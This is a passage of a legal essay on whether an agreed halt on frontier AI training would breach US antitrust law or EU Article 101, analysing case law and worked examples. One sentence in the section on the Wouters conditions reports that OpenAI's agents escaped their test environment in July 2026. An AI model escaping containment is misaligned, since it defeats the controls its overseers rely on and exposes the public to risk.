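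The Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule of reason. It was willing to weigh the first argument, but it unanimously upheld an order against the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, because the NCAA had not shown that it needed such strict rules to keep college sport distinct. It refused to treat the second argument specially. It cited its decisions in the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases, and said that anyone who wanted an exemption for a worthy social aim should ask Congress.

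Of these four defeats, only the trial lawyers' was clearly a per se case. The Court decided against the dentists and the NCAA under the rule of reason. The engineers' case is harder to classify. The engineers' society, NSPE, describes it as an application of the per se rule, but the Court in the dentists' case cited it as an example of reluctance to apply that rule to professional associations. Under either classification, Stevens was explaining what the rule of reason permits. *Rethinking the Rule of Reason*, an article on the decision, argues that the decision's real importance was that it excluded everything except the effect on competition.

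Even if a court classified a halt more leniently because of its safety motive, that motive probably would not count as a justification under the rule of reason. The labs could defend the halt by its benefits to competition, but protecting the public would not count as one unless a court departed from the engineers' case.

### MIT's fuller hearing

The best authority for the labs is *United States v. Brown University*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1993. The facts here come from Quimbee's summary of the case for law students. In 1958 MIT and the eight Ivy League universities formed a group to coordinate financial aid. They agreed to award aid only according to need, to measure need by a standard method and to meet once a year to set the aid for students admitted to more than one of the schools. A student admitted to both Harvard and MIT therefore could not use one school's aid offer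 to negotiate a better one from the other.

The Ivy League universities settled with the government, but MIT went to trial. In its trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (1992) called MIT's justifications "irrelevant and unpersuasive". MIT (1992) answered that non-economic justifications are relevant under the rule of reason. The trial judge applied a shortened version of that test and ruled against MIT.

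In *United States v. Brown University*, the appeals court reversed the judgment. It agreed that awarding financial aid was commerce and that the Sherman Act applied. But it thought the arrangement deserved more than "a conclusory rejection under the per se rule", given the institutions involved, and that the trial judge should have properly considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications". The judges were also less certain that the arrangement was anticompetitive because the universities professed altruism and apparently had no wish to increase revenue. A good motive therefore helped to change the classification. Judge Weis doubted that the Act covered student aid at all. He recalled Senator Sherman's remark that he saw no more reason for the Act to cover temperance societies than churches or schoolhouses.

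A lab's lawyer would cite the case but could not rely on it heavily. MIT is a nonprofit university, while the labs sell their models commercially and answer to investors. MIT could also present much of the social good as a benefit to its own customers, because students who could not otherwise have afforded these universities would have more choice. The labs would be asking a court to count out-of-market benefits to people who buy nothing from them, which is a harder argument to make.

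No court decided whether MIT's reasons were good enough, because the parties settled. In 1994 Congress gave universities a limited exemption for agreements on need-based aid, and it let the exemption expire in 2022. Rooney (2019) still cited the case in a lecture for the idea that courts should consider the qualitative purpose of higher education. In 2021 the NCAA, whose members are also mostly nonprofit colleges, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court and lost.

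### Danger to people outside the market

Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. He thinks a court might therefore treat pauses "more charitably" if they were monitored and began only when a model failed a test.

He could have made a stronger case for this. In the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the idea that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers can choose among offers. That reasoning works reasonably well when the buyer will own the building and be held responsible if it collapses, but much less well when the danger falls on strangers. A company choosing between two AI models has little reason to pay more for the one less likely to help someone start a pandemic on another continent, and no lab could compensate the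 victims afterwards.

The dentists' case offers some support too. Justice White gave a reason for expecting the market to look after patients, which was that insurers compete for the business of employers and unions and so have reason to pay for adequate care. The labs could try to show that nobody in their market has a comparable incentive to protect outsiders. They could also say that the arrangement is new. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement.

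But the earlier cases also involved harm to outsiders. People who drive across a bridge have no contract with the engineer, and Stevens mentioned harm "to the public at large". He also wrote that the Act prevents judges from asking whether competition is good or bad, even if there are occasional exceptions to its benefits. The remaining distinction is mainly the scale of the danger and the possibility that some of it is irreversible. A judge could consider these powerful reasons for Congress to act quickly and still think that private companies should not make the decision.

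Felstead himself thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, and he expects a lab's general counsel to worry about years of litigation whatever the outcome. His suggestion seems much more likely to persuade a judge not to apply the per se rule than to succeed as a complete defence.

### Why agreeing to stop does not reveal the motive

A court willing to consider a safety motive would still have to decide whether the labs were really acting for the public, and it could not determine that from their agreement alone. Suppose two labs, A and B, share revenue of 40, and a training run costs 10. If both train, each earns 20 and keeps 10 after paying for its run. If neither trains, each keeps the full 20. If only one trains, it attracts most of the customers and earns 35, or 25 after costs, while the other gets 5.

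| | B trains | B does not train |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | A 10, B 10 | A 25, B 5 |
| **A does not train** | A 5, B 25 | A 20, B 20 |

Labs A and B each earn 5 more by training, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both train and each earns 10. If they agree to halt, each earns 20, double the profit, even though the figures include no safety benefit. Customers pay 40 in either case, but under the halt they get last year's models.

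Now suppose that A's directors are terrified of the next model and B's directors care only about money. Both would sign the same agreement and want the same inspections, A because a secret training run might be catastrophic and B because it might leave B with 5. Strict verification is therefore poor evidence of good faith, since a cartel also needs to catch cheating.

This example would be awkward for the labs in court. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the trial lawyers' comparison with the Mississippi boycotters because competitors "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition", a phrase it took from an earlier case. Even if their directors are frightened, the two labs also stand to profit.

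### What evidence could show

Some of the best evidence of motive would be the labs' own financial forecasts from before anyone proposed a halt. These would show whether the labs expected new models to bring in new business or only to move customers from one lab to the other, as the example assumes. If new models brought in enough new business that two labs that both trained shared revenue of 70, each would keep 25. A halt would then cost each lab 5, and greed would no longer explain why they had agreed to it.

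How the labs used the savings would also matter. In the original example, each lab's entire gain from the halt is the 10 it does not spend on training. If the agreement required each lab to spend that 10 on safety research, each would earn 10, the same as when both train. Customers would still lose the better models, but the labs would have given up the extra profit that makes their motive suspect.

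A court might also look at what each lab had done alone. In the example, a lab that cares only about money never stops by itself, since it loses 5 whatever its rival does. A costly delay that a lab chose independently is therefore some evidence that its safety motive is sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI could both point to delays or pauses in their own training during 2026, although a plaintiff would ask whether the real reason was a shortage of chips or a security repair. Never having stopped alone is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a lab may sincerely have believed that doing so would just put a less careful company in front.

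The terms of the halt are also evidence of its motive. Blackmun objected that the engineers' ban covered many projects where bidding did not pose the danger they described. If a halt covered models that had passed every safety test, or continued after the labs had fixed the problem that prompted it, a judge could reasonably suspect that safety was not the main concern.

In the dentists' case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1974 presentation by a future founder of the Federation as revealing about the dentists' motives. He had told colleagues that they were "fighting an economic war" and that "the name of the game is money". In a case about a halt, the customers' lawyers would search years of messages for similar remarks about the cost of the next training run, the price of existing models or the value of the company's shares.

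A safety-motivated halt would probably have some commercial motive too, because large companies rarely do anything for a single reason. A lab's safety researchers might be desperate for a halt while its finance staff were relieved to postpone an enormous expense. US courts have no formula for dividing an agreement between its good and bad motives. When the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the protection given to the Mississippi boycotters, it quoted its own earlier description of a company that was "at least partially motivated by the desire to lessen competition". That ruling was about free speech, but it suggests that a partly selfish motive can be enough to lose a judge's sympathy.

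In theory, under Brandeis's rule, bad intentions should not condemn a harmless agreement, just as good intentions do not save a harmful one. In practice, a halt would significantly restrict what the labs make, and evidence of their motives could hurt them more than it helps. The trial lawyers lost even though the Court was willing to assume that they had served a worthwhile cause, whereas one embarrassing message could make a judge doubt everything the labs said about safety.

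## Can a safety aim take an agreement outside the EU prohibition?

EU law gives the labs two ways to raise a safety aim before the question of exemption. They could argue that the danger they want to prevent is part of the halt's context, so a court should not classify the halt as a restriction by object. They could also invoke the Wouters exception, but since December 2023 they can do so only if the first argument succeeds.

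### How judges identify a restriction by object

The European Court of Justice set out its current test for restrictions of competition "by object" in *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about football. Judges still look at an agreement's content, context and objectives, and they must interpret the category strictly. But the judgment's first examples are cartels that fix prices, limit production capacity or allocate customers.

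The context includes the nature of the product and how the market really works. Under the CJEU's judgment in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), a court can limit its study of the context to what is strictly necessary if competitors simply divide a market among themselves. For less obviously harmful agreements, it must look further, including at the sector's rules and institutions where these matter.

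The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-67/13 P Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v Commission* (2014) concerned a card payment system shared by French banks, which adopted fees for members that issued many cards but signed up few shops to accept them. The European Commission and the EU's lower court, the General Court, saw the fees as a restriction by object because they made it expensive for new members to issue cards. The CJEU held that the General Court had not justified this conclusion. A card system needs both cardholders and shops, and the fees could have been a way to stop some banks from relying on the efforts of others. The banks still lost in 2016, when the General Court found that the fees had restrictive effects.

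The CJEU's *Generics (UK) and Others* (2020) concerned payments to keep competitors out. GSK sold the antidepressant paroxetine. Anyone could use the active ingredient, but GSK held a patent on one process for making it. Two generic manufacturers were in litigation with GSK over that patent. GSK settled by giving them far more than it saved in legal costs, and in return they agreed to keep their own versions off the market and stop challenging the patent.

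The judges accepted that the patent dispute was genuine and that such a settlement does not always restrict competition by object. It does so if the payments cannot have "any explanation other than the commercial interest" of the companies in not competing. The companies could also point to benefits for competition, but these had to be proven, specific to the agreement and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about how harmful it was. A slight fall in the price of paroxetine was not enough to raise that doubt.

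The judges wrote the phrase about other explanations to work out what GSK had been paying for, so it may not help labs that would explain a halt by its safety aim. They also repeated that EU law has no rule of reason, so a court does not weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms when deciding whether it restricts competition.

### Washing machines and drinking water

As in *BIDS*, EU judges take an agreement's objectives to be what it is designed to do to competition, not what its members privately wanted. The CJEU's *IAZ v Commission* (1983) is a closer comparison to a training halt because the agreement in that case had a real safety purpose.

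Belgian decrees of 1965 and 1966 made water companies responsible for the quality of drinking water. The companies let households connect a washing machine or dishwasher only if it had a device to stop dirty water from flowing back into the pipes. Inspectors at first checked machines in people's homes, which meant taking them apart. The water companies' association later moved the checks to the manufacturer's or importer's premises and kept a list of approved models. In December 1978 it agreed on a simpler system with manufacturers and official importers, who would check their own models and label each machine that met the rules.

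An electricity trade body sold the labels only to manufacturers and sole importers, so a dealer who imported machines independently could not get them, even for safe machines. Advertisements warned the public not to buy unlabelled machines. At a meeting before the agreement was made, the trade body had called it a "weapon" against independent imports. At another meeting, it predicted that sales of unlabelled machines would fall even if the machines met the water companies' requirements.

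The European Commission fined each of the participants who later challenged its decision between 9,500 and 76,500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro). The CJEU agreed that the agreement's purpose was to restrict competition, "notwithstanding the fact that it also pursues the objective of protecting public health". It did not matter that some of the participants might not have intended to restrict competition.

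The labs could try to distinguish the Belgian case. Refusing labels to independent importers did nothing to protect the water supply, whereas stopping dangerous training would be the purpose of a halt. That difference would help the labs show that the restriction was necessary, if a court reached that question. It would help less with classification, because the restriction would be the main content of their agreement, while in the Belgian case it was added to a useful system of checks.

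As in the United States, evidence of intent would probably help the labs' opponents more than the labs. The judges relied on the trade body's remarks to establish the agreement's purpose, but a sincere message about pandemics would not settle the case in the labs' favour.

### How the Wouters exception works

The exception comes from a 2002 European judgment about Dutch lawyers. The Dutch Bar prohibited its members from forming full partnerships with accountants, and a lawyer named Wouters, who wanted to join one, challenged the ban. The judges accepted that it restricted competition, since some clients would have liked to buy legal and accounting services from one firm. But they also considered why the Bar had adopted it. The judgment, as reproduced on Lexploria, refers to the need for rules on professional ethics, supervision and liability, which give clients guarantees of "integrity and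 experience". Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, and accountants were not under a comparable duty. The judges held that the Bar could reasonably have thought the ban necessary, so the ban did not infringe the Treaty.

In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the judges extended this reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers, suspended after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, challenged the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules. The rules barred athletes from competing if their nandrolone level exceeded a set limit. This restricted competition among athletes, but it also kept sport fair and protected their health. The judges held that the rules fell outside the prohibition.

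The nandrolone limit is a convenient example of the steps:

1. The rule must have a legitimate aim in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive. Fair and healthy sport is such an aim.
2. The restriction must be inherent in pursuing that aim. Rules against doping would achieve little if athletes who broke them could carry on competing.
3. The restriction must be proportionate. It has to help achieve the aim, no milder measure may work equally well, and the harm to competition must not be excessive, which it would be if all competition disappeared.

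The labs would much rather use this exception than seek an exemption under Article 101(3), because the CJEU has said that the conditions for an exemption are stricter. An exemption also requires benefits for consumers, whereas the exception can cover wider public interests, such as the proper administration of justice. Protecting people who have never bought anything from an AI company would fit naturally under the exception.

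### Minimum haulage rates and road safety

The CJEU's *API* (2014) shows how a safety argument can fail these tests. An Italian law required customers to pay road hauliers at least their minimum operating costs, partly to protect road safety. The worry, much like that of the American engineers, was that a haulier who is paid too little may skimp on maintenance or rest. A body called the Osservatorio set the minimum costs in November 2011. For a van of up to 3.5 tonnes travelling between 101 and 150 kilometres, the minimum was 90.9 cents per kilometre, so a customer had to pay at least €109 for a 120-kilometre trip.

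Italian law made these rates binding, but the judges still treated the Osservatorio as an association of companies. Representatives of hauliers and their customers held eight of its ten seats. The law gave the Osservatorio only a vague instruction about safety, and no official reviewed its figures. At one meeting, a member had objected to a proposal because of his own association's interests. The judges described the result as horizontal price-fixing.

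They accepted that road safety might be a legitimate aim but rejected the defence for several reasons. The law established no link between the minimum rates and safer roads. Its exceptions were also hard to reconcile with a concern for safety, since customers could negotiate freely over work of up to 100 kilometres a day and trade associations could agree on other departures. A haulier that charged less had no way to prove that it obeyed every safety rule. Rules on working hours, rest and vehicle inspections also protected the public better and restricted competition less.

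A halt could have similar weaknesses. Its supporters would need evidence that stopping training reduces the danger, and they would have trouble justifying an exception that let one company finish a run already under way. They would also have to explain why a lab could not continue if it proved its new model was safe. The labs' case is stronger in one respect, because a halt would prevent the dangerous activity itself, whereas the hauliers' rates could affect safety only indirectly, through the money they brought in.

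In *API*, the judges rejected the safety defence "without there being any need to consider" whether the exception could ever cover a price agreement.

### The rulings of December 2023

The CJEU settled the matter in three sports cases on December 21, 2023. In *European Superleague*, FIFA and UEFA, which run world and European football, had given themselves the power to approve any new competition between clubs. Clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one could face sanctions. The court accepted that common rules for football are legitimate in principle. But FIFA and UEFA organised competitions themselves, and no clear criteria limited their power to exclude rivals. The court therefore held that the approval and sanctions rules restricted competition by object.

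They then held that the Wouters exception does not apply to such restrictions, even if the parties have legitimate aims. Companies whose agreement restricts competition by object can seek an exemption only under Article 101(3).

In the second case, the International Skating Union required its approval for new skating events and controlled which skaters remained eligible to compete. The European Commission found in 2017 that these rules restricted competition by object, and the General Court agreed, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Showing anti-competitiveness the red card*. The CJEU upheld that finding. The third case, *Royal Antwerp*, concerned rules that made football clubs include a minimum number of locally trained players. The CJEU left the Belgian court to classify the rules, but again said that the exception was unavailable if they restricted competition by object.

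This reversed the order in which many lawyers had applied the law. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024) explains that, under the older reading, a rule that satisfied the Wouters test did not restrict competition, so nobody needed to classify it. It concludes that "this is no longer good law." The criticism in the title seems fair, because the judges in *European Superleague* cited *API* in support of the new limit, although they had expressly left the question open in *API*.

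The CJEU explained the limit in a 2024 case about football transfers, and again in *CD Tondela*, by saying that a restriction by object harms consumers and other users too much for any court to regard it as justified and proportionate. That assumption is reasonable for rules that keep a rival football competition off television, but it seems much less secure when the benefit might be preventing a pandemic. The labs could ask the CJEU to reconsider it for a benefit that large, but the judges have stated the rule without any exception for grave dangers.

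### Football clubs in a pandemic

The labs can draw more support from the rulings of 2026, particularly *CD Tondela*, which concerned a temporary agreement between competitors during an emergency. Portugal's professional football league suspended its season on March 12, 2020, because of COVID-19, with ten fixtures still to play in each of its two divisions. Many players' contracts were due to expire on June 30, and nobody knew whether the season would be over by then. On April 7 the presidents of the first-division clubs met by video and agreed that their clubs would not hire any player who ended his contract with another club by citing difficulties caused by the pandemic. Most second-division clubs joined the next day.

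Portugal's competition authority suspended the agreement in May 2020 and ruled in 2022 that it restricted competition by object. The clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU replied that the agreement was a manifest restriction of competition for players, and that a pandemic does not in itself justify an exception to the Treaty. But it also told the Portuguese court to take the circumstances into account. Without the agreement, rich clubs might have weakened their rivals by hiring their players before the season resumed. The agreement could therefore have had a second aim that favoured competition: keeping the teams stable so that the remaining matches would be fair.

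The Portuguese court must classify the agreement as a restriction by object unless it can give specific, competition-based reasons not to. Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026) interprets the ruling as confirming that context can change the assessment of an agreement that looks manifestly restrictive.

The judges added a limit by describing the clubs' situation as "fundamentally different" from one in which companies restrict competition while pursuing other aims that are "legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint". Fair matches are part of how football clubs compete. Public safety is a more important aim, but it looks neutral in this sense because it concerns people's lives rather than how companies compete.

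Two later rulings also left room for rules that serve a legitimate aim, provided they do not restrict competition by object. The CJEU's *ROGON and Others* (July 9, 2026) concerned the German football association's rules on how clubs and players use agents. The court held that the Wouters exception can cover rules that affect outsiders, in this case the agents, but repeated that it cannot cover restrictions by object. A week later, the court ruled on FIFA's worldwide regulations for agents. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, it held that the provisions on representing more than one party did not restrict competition by object, and left the national court to assess their effects.

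### How a court would probably classify a halt

The argument that a halt restricts competition by object is fairly simple. The labs would promise each other not to make better models for a time. A court could readily compare this to a limit on production capacity, and the Treaty lists limits on technical development among its examples of prohibited agreements. With most leading developers taking part, little competition would remain at the frontier. The halt's supporters would also struggle to deny that it was aimed at competition, since they usually argue that the race between the labs creates the danger.

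The labs could reply that a halt is too unusual for a court to treat as an ordinary cartel. They would not fix prices or divide up customers, and they would still compete to sell their existing models. A judge who accepted this would have to look closely at the context, including the evidence of danger. The labs could then cite *Generics* and argue that their agreement had an explanation other than a wish to avoid competition.

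After *CD Tondela*, the labs would do better to claim an aim that favours competition. Suppose one lab spends three months testing a model for dangerous capabilities while its rival skips the tests, releases first and takes most of the customers. The careful lab will be under pressure to skip the tests next time. The labs could argue that a halt would let them agree on proper tests and then compete on quality without this pressure, much as football clubs need stable teams for a fair season.

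The comparison has several problems. Football clubs need opponents to produce a match, but a lab can train and sell a model without rivals. The clubs restricted competition for a limited group of players to protect competition between whole teams, whereas the labs would suspend the same competition they claimed to be improving. Under *Generics*, the labs would also have to prove that the benefit to competition was specific to the halt and substantial. A promise of healthier competition later would probably not be enough, especially if the labs could have agreed on the tests without stopping.

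They might argue instead that a catastrophe would destroy the market for AI, so preventing one preserves competition. The Irish beef processors also said their plan would strengthen their industry, but that did not change how the plan was classified.

The labs could also argue that safety law already prohibits reckless training, so a halt would only make them do what the law requires. If a particular training run were clearly illegal, an agreement not to do it might restrict very little. But the CJEU remarked in *Generics* that public authorities, not private companies, are responsible for ensuring that companies comply with statutory requirements. A general duty to manage risks would hardly authorise competitors to decide together that they must all stop.

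The argument for classifying a broad halt as a restriction by object is therefore stronger than the labs' argument from context. The labs' argument would be more plausible if the halt covered only models that had failed a specific test, because the labs could still compete to build frontier models that passed. No EU court has ruled on either kind of agreement, and after *CD Tondela* a judge would at least have to explain why the danger did not affect the classification.

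### What the labs would have to prove next

If a court decided that a halt did not restrict competition by object, whoever challenged it would have to show that it had restrictive effects. That would probably not be difficult if customers had to wait longer for better models. The labs could then rely on the Wouters exception, under which their safety aim would count in full. Under CJEU case law, they would have to prove every condition of the exception with convincing evidence.

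The labs would first have to show that the exception applies to companies like them. Most of the successful cases concerned bodies that regulated a profession or a sport. In *CD Tondela* the judges said that the exception covers any form of coordination between an association and its members, which might include a halt organised through an industry body. They did not say that it covers a private contract between a few large companies. But the general wording in *ROGON* refers to agreements between undertakings, the EU term for businesses, so the labs would have a respectable but untested argument.

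Protecting the public from catastrophe would almost certainly qualify as a legitimate aim, but it is less certain that a halt would achieve it. If a capable developer outside the agreement kept training, it might create the same danger, possibly while taking fewer precautions.

The labs would also need to explain why milder measures, such as testing new models and withholding the dangerous ones from sale, would not work as well as stopping training. They would answer that some dangers arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026. An opponent could respond that better security might have prevented the escape with much less harm to competition. The labs would therefore need evidence about the particular models they had agreed not to train, and evidence that nobody could make training them safe enough in the meantime.

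## Does it matter that training is restrained rather than sales?

Whatever their motives, the labs can also argue that the agreement would cover only training, which is an input to products that nobody can buy yet. During a halt, they would keep selling their existing models, each setting its own prices and selling as much as customers wanted.

The argument that restraining training differs from restraining sales has some merit. Idling a kiln reduces the supply of a product people are buying now. A training halt might even increase supply, because training and running models both take large numbers of specialised chips, and the labs could use some of the freed chips to sell more of what they already have. But customers would lose improvements to the models, so the argument works only if competition law protects improvement less firmly than it protects quantity and price.

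### Capacity, technical development and investment

Crisis cartels often don't restrict sales either. The cement makers and the Irish beef processors targeted capacity and left each company to set its own prices, and even the oil companies in *Socony* never agreed on what to charge their own customers. An agreement to limit production is usually enough to change prices.

The labs could answer that a kiln makes the same cement customers already buy, whereas a training run makes something new. In the European Union, that difference would not take the halt outside Article 101(1)(b), which gives as examples of prohibited agreements those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A halt would limit technical development almost by definition. It would also limit investment, because a frontier training run is among the largest investments a lab makes. If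 a court regarded the trained model as the product, the halt would limit production as well.

A listed agreement is prohibited only if it also restricts competition by object or effect. Competitors who do research together, for example, nearly always limit their separate efforts to some extent, and that alone does not make their agreement unlawful. But nothing in the Treaty supports the idea that companies are free to agree on whatever happens before a sale.

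The Sherman Act has no such list, but Felstead counts lower quality and stifled innovation, as well as higher prices, among the harms US law is meant to prevent.

### How a fixed price can become a higher one

Suppose a typical subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI model that completes 40 useful tasks a month, or 50 cents a task. The lab had planned to release a better model on January 1 that would complete 50 tasks a month for the same $20, or 40 cents a task. A halt delays the release to July 1.

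| January to June | Without a halt | With a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription payments | $120 | $120 |
| Tasks completed | 300 | 240 |
| Price per task | 40 cents | 50 cents |

Her bill never changes, but she pays 25 percent more for each task than she would have paid without the halt. At 40 cents each, her 240 tasks would have cost $96, so the delay costs her $24, or $24 million for a million subscribers like her. Economists call the price per task a quality-adjusted price, and it can be too high even when nobody has raised or agreed on the advertised price.

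The labs would dispute the assumptions. If the new model had cost $25 a month, subscribers would have paid 50 cents a task either way, and the only loss would have been to people who would gladly have paid $25 for a better model. Some subscribers might not have used the extra capability, since someone who wants help with letters gains little from a model that is better at chemistry.

The labs' freedom to set prices could also matter. If they competed harder on price during the halt and the subscription fell to $16, the subscriber would again pay 40 cents a task. But a halt removes one of the main pressures to cut prices, a rival's better model. In the example, a lab still selling the old model in January would have had to charge $16 to match the new model's price per task, but under the halt there is no new model to match.

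Customers suing for damages would need a calculation like this to show how much they had lost. Nobody would need one to establish the infringement itself if a US court applied the per se rule or an EU court found a restriction by object.

### Five carmakers and the size of a tank

The closest European precedent is the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), usually called *Car Emissions*. It concerned Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their diesel engines produced nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants. A system called selective catalytic reduction could remove them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust gas. According to the law firm Ashurst, EU law introduced minimum emission standards in 2007, and the carmakers held regular technical meetings about developing the system to meet them.

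Between June 25, 2009 and October 1, 2014, they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about how much AdBlue an average car would use.

These details limited how clean the cars could be. Suppose every company fits a 16-litre tank and promises 16,000 kilometres between refills. A car can then use only one litre per 1,000 kilometres. Using 1.5 litres would clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car would need a 24-litre tank or a refill after less than 11,000 kilometres. A company that keeps to the agreed tank size and distance therefore has little room to offer a cleaner car.

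The European Commission classified the agreement as a restriction by object even though it did not fix car prices or limit how many cars anyone could sell. The Commission's announcement, reprinted by EU Reporter, described the infringement as "a limitation of technical development" and cited Article 101(1)(b). Margrethe Vestager, who was in charge of EU competition policy, said the companies had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required but had avoided competing to use its full potential.

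The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW almost €373 million, about €875 million in total. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that Daimler avoided its entire fine, about €727 million, because it had reported the conduct. This was the first time the Commission had prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20 percent. The labs would have trouble asking for the same discount because there is now a precedent.

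Volkswagen objected that the Commission was "entering new judicial territory" by treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. The decision is also weaker authority than a court judgment. The companies settled, and Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* (2021) notes that all ultimately admitted taking part, so the Commission did not have to prove its theory against companies that contested the case.

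Even so, the labs would find it hard to distinguish their case from this decision. The carmakers left sales and prices alone, as the labs would, and restrained only the development of future cars. They also restrained much less than the labs would. Their cars could still become faster, safer or cheaper to run while one feature stayed within agreed limits, whereas a halt would postpone general improvement in frontier models.

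### The technical work the Commission left alone

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the carmakers about other joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. They had developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue, standardised the opening for refilling the tank, discussed quality standards for the liquid, and drawn up joint specifications for some parts.

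The department reasoned that the specifications set minimum requirements and that each company remained free to demand more. The carmakers had chosen to focus their joint work on liquid-based systems, but each could still develop and sell other technologies. The department also saw no sign that the standard opening or the quality standards made the cleaning less effective. These were the department's views, not a formal Commission decision, but they suggest a rough test, which is that joint work becomes a problem when it stops a company from doing better alone.

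Under that test, a halt would set only a minimum for safety, because each lab could still spend more on it than its rivals. But it would set a maximum for capability, which is much of what customers pay for. The reasoning in the letter would probably allow the labs to develop a shared test for dangerous models, but a promise that none of them will train a better model is much closer to the agreement on tank sizes.

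The department also accepted that the carmakers could prepare a common position on future emission laws, provided they did not use those discussions to coordinate their market conduct. By the same reasoning, labs could jointly ask legislators to order a halt, but doing so would not entitle them to agree on their own halt while they waited.

### The smog case

An American case half a century earlier more closely resembled an agreed delay. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, charging them with conspiring to eliminate competition in the research, development, manufacture and installation of pollution control equipment (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1969).

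The companies had signed a patent-sharing agreement in 1955 and exchanged technical data on pollution control. Under the arrangement, no company could announce or offer a device it had developed unless the others agreed. Companies that share research may have good reasons for such a rule, but it also lets the slowest company block the others from releasing their devices.

The best-known allegation concerned a simple device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that General Motors had developed the device, which cost the buyer $5 to $10, and that the industry had fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models. The Justice Department said the companies could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. Fifteen states alleged in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970)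 that the companies had agreed in 1961 to hold the device back outside California until the 1963 model year, even though at least some manufacturers had been willing to install it sooner. The states also alleged that the companies had agreed in late 1962 to delay an improved version, which California's pollution board had indicated it would make compulsory.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing. The federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the cooperation the government wanted. The labs would probably make the same complaint if officials urged them to coordinate and then sued them for it.

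No court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months, but the government dismissed it without an indictment. In the civil suit, the government asked for an order against future violations but did not seek damages. The parties settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge makes into a binding order. States and cities objected because they wanted a judgment they could use in their own damages suits. The judge approved the decree over their objections, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed his ruling.

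The same district court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which replaced the terms of the original decree, prohibited the companies from conspiring to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution control devices. It specifically prohibited agreements to delay installation or to restrain each company's own decision about when to install. It still allowed lawful joint research. According to the judgment, the complaint stated a valid claim under section 1, but the judgment contained no finding or admission that anyone had broken the law.

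The case is therefore good evidence of how enforcers see an agreed delay, but not of how a court would classify one. Nothing in the complaint depended on the price of cars. The government eventually brought a civil suit, which might suggest that it considered the conduct less clear-cut than ordinary price-fixing, though prosecutors may drop a criminal case for many reasons, including weak evidence.

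### Holding back a safer product and a dangerous one

The carmakers allegedly kept cleaner cars from the public, while a halt would keep back models that its supporters consider dangerous. It is hard to find a step in the legal analysis where this difference matters, although most people would think it more important than any similarity between a tank and a training run, and the labs would stress it.

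In *Car Emissions*, the European Commission based the infringement on lost competition over features that mattered to customers. Vestager said that buyers had lost the chance to choose less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Business customers want more capable models at least as much as drivers wanted cleaner cars. The Commission did not need to prove that the exhaust had harmed anyone's health, and the people who breathed it were not necessarily the buyers. If harm to outsiders was not part of the infringement, the labs cannot avoid liability merely by showing that their agreement would have protected outsiders.

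Judge Real drew the same line more sharply in a later smog ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). After the consent decree, states and cities had asked the court to make the carmakers fit pollution devices, at their own expense, to cars they had already sold. He assumed that the companies had some agreement to delay known devices, but still dismissed more than thirty suits. He thought smog was a nuisance, the legal term for an activity that unreasonably harms the public or one's neighbours, and that the plaintiffs were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form".

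In his view, the only purpose of the antitrust laws was to guarantee a free market where a consumer could get "the best possible product for the least possible expense". That purpose excluded people who complained about the air, but it would include people who complained that an agreed six-month delay had denied them a better model.

The labs could argue from this ruling that if an agreement to delay a safety device was a matter for nuisance law, an agreement to prevent a dangerous activity belongs to safety law too. But Judge Real was deciding what remedies the plaintiffs could have, not whether the agreement was legal. He also stressed that the plaintiffs did not allege any conspiracy in the sale of cars themselves. A halt, by contrast, would restrict the main product over which the labs compete.

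By his reasoning, a court may not count harm to the health of people in Los Angeles against an agreement, so it is hard to see why it should count the safety of outsiders in favour of one. This result is somewhat unattractive, because a judge would be ignoring the most important consequences of both agreements. It follows from asking only about competition, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in the engineers' case.

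Competition law could more easily take the danger into account if it fell on the labs' own customers. Suppose a new model completes 50 tasks a month but occasionally deletes its user's files. Many subscribers might prefer the old model, and they might be no worse off if the lab delayed the new one to fix the fault. The labs could present that as a point about quality, which competition law already considers. But each lab would then have less need of an agreement, because it would lose customers if it didn't fix the fault itself. The risks that lead people to propose a halt, however, fall mostly on outsiders.

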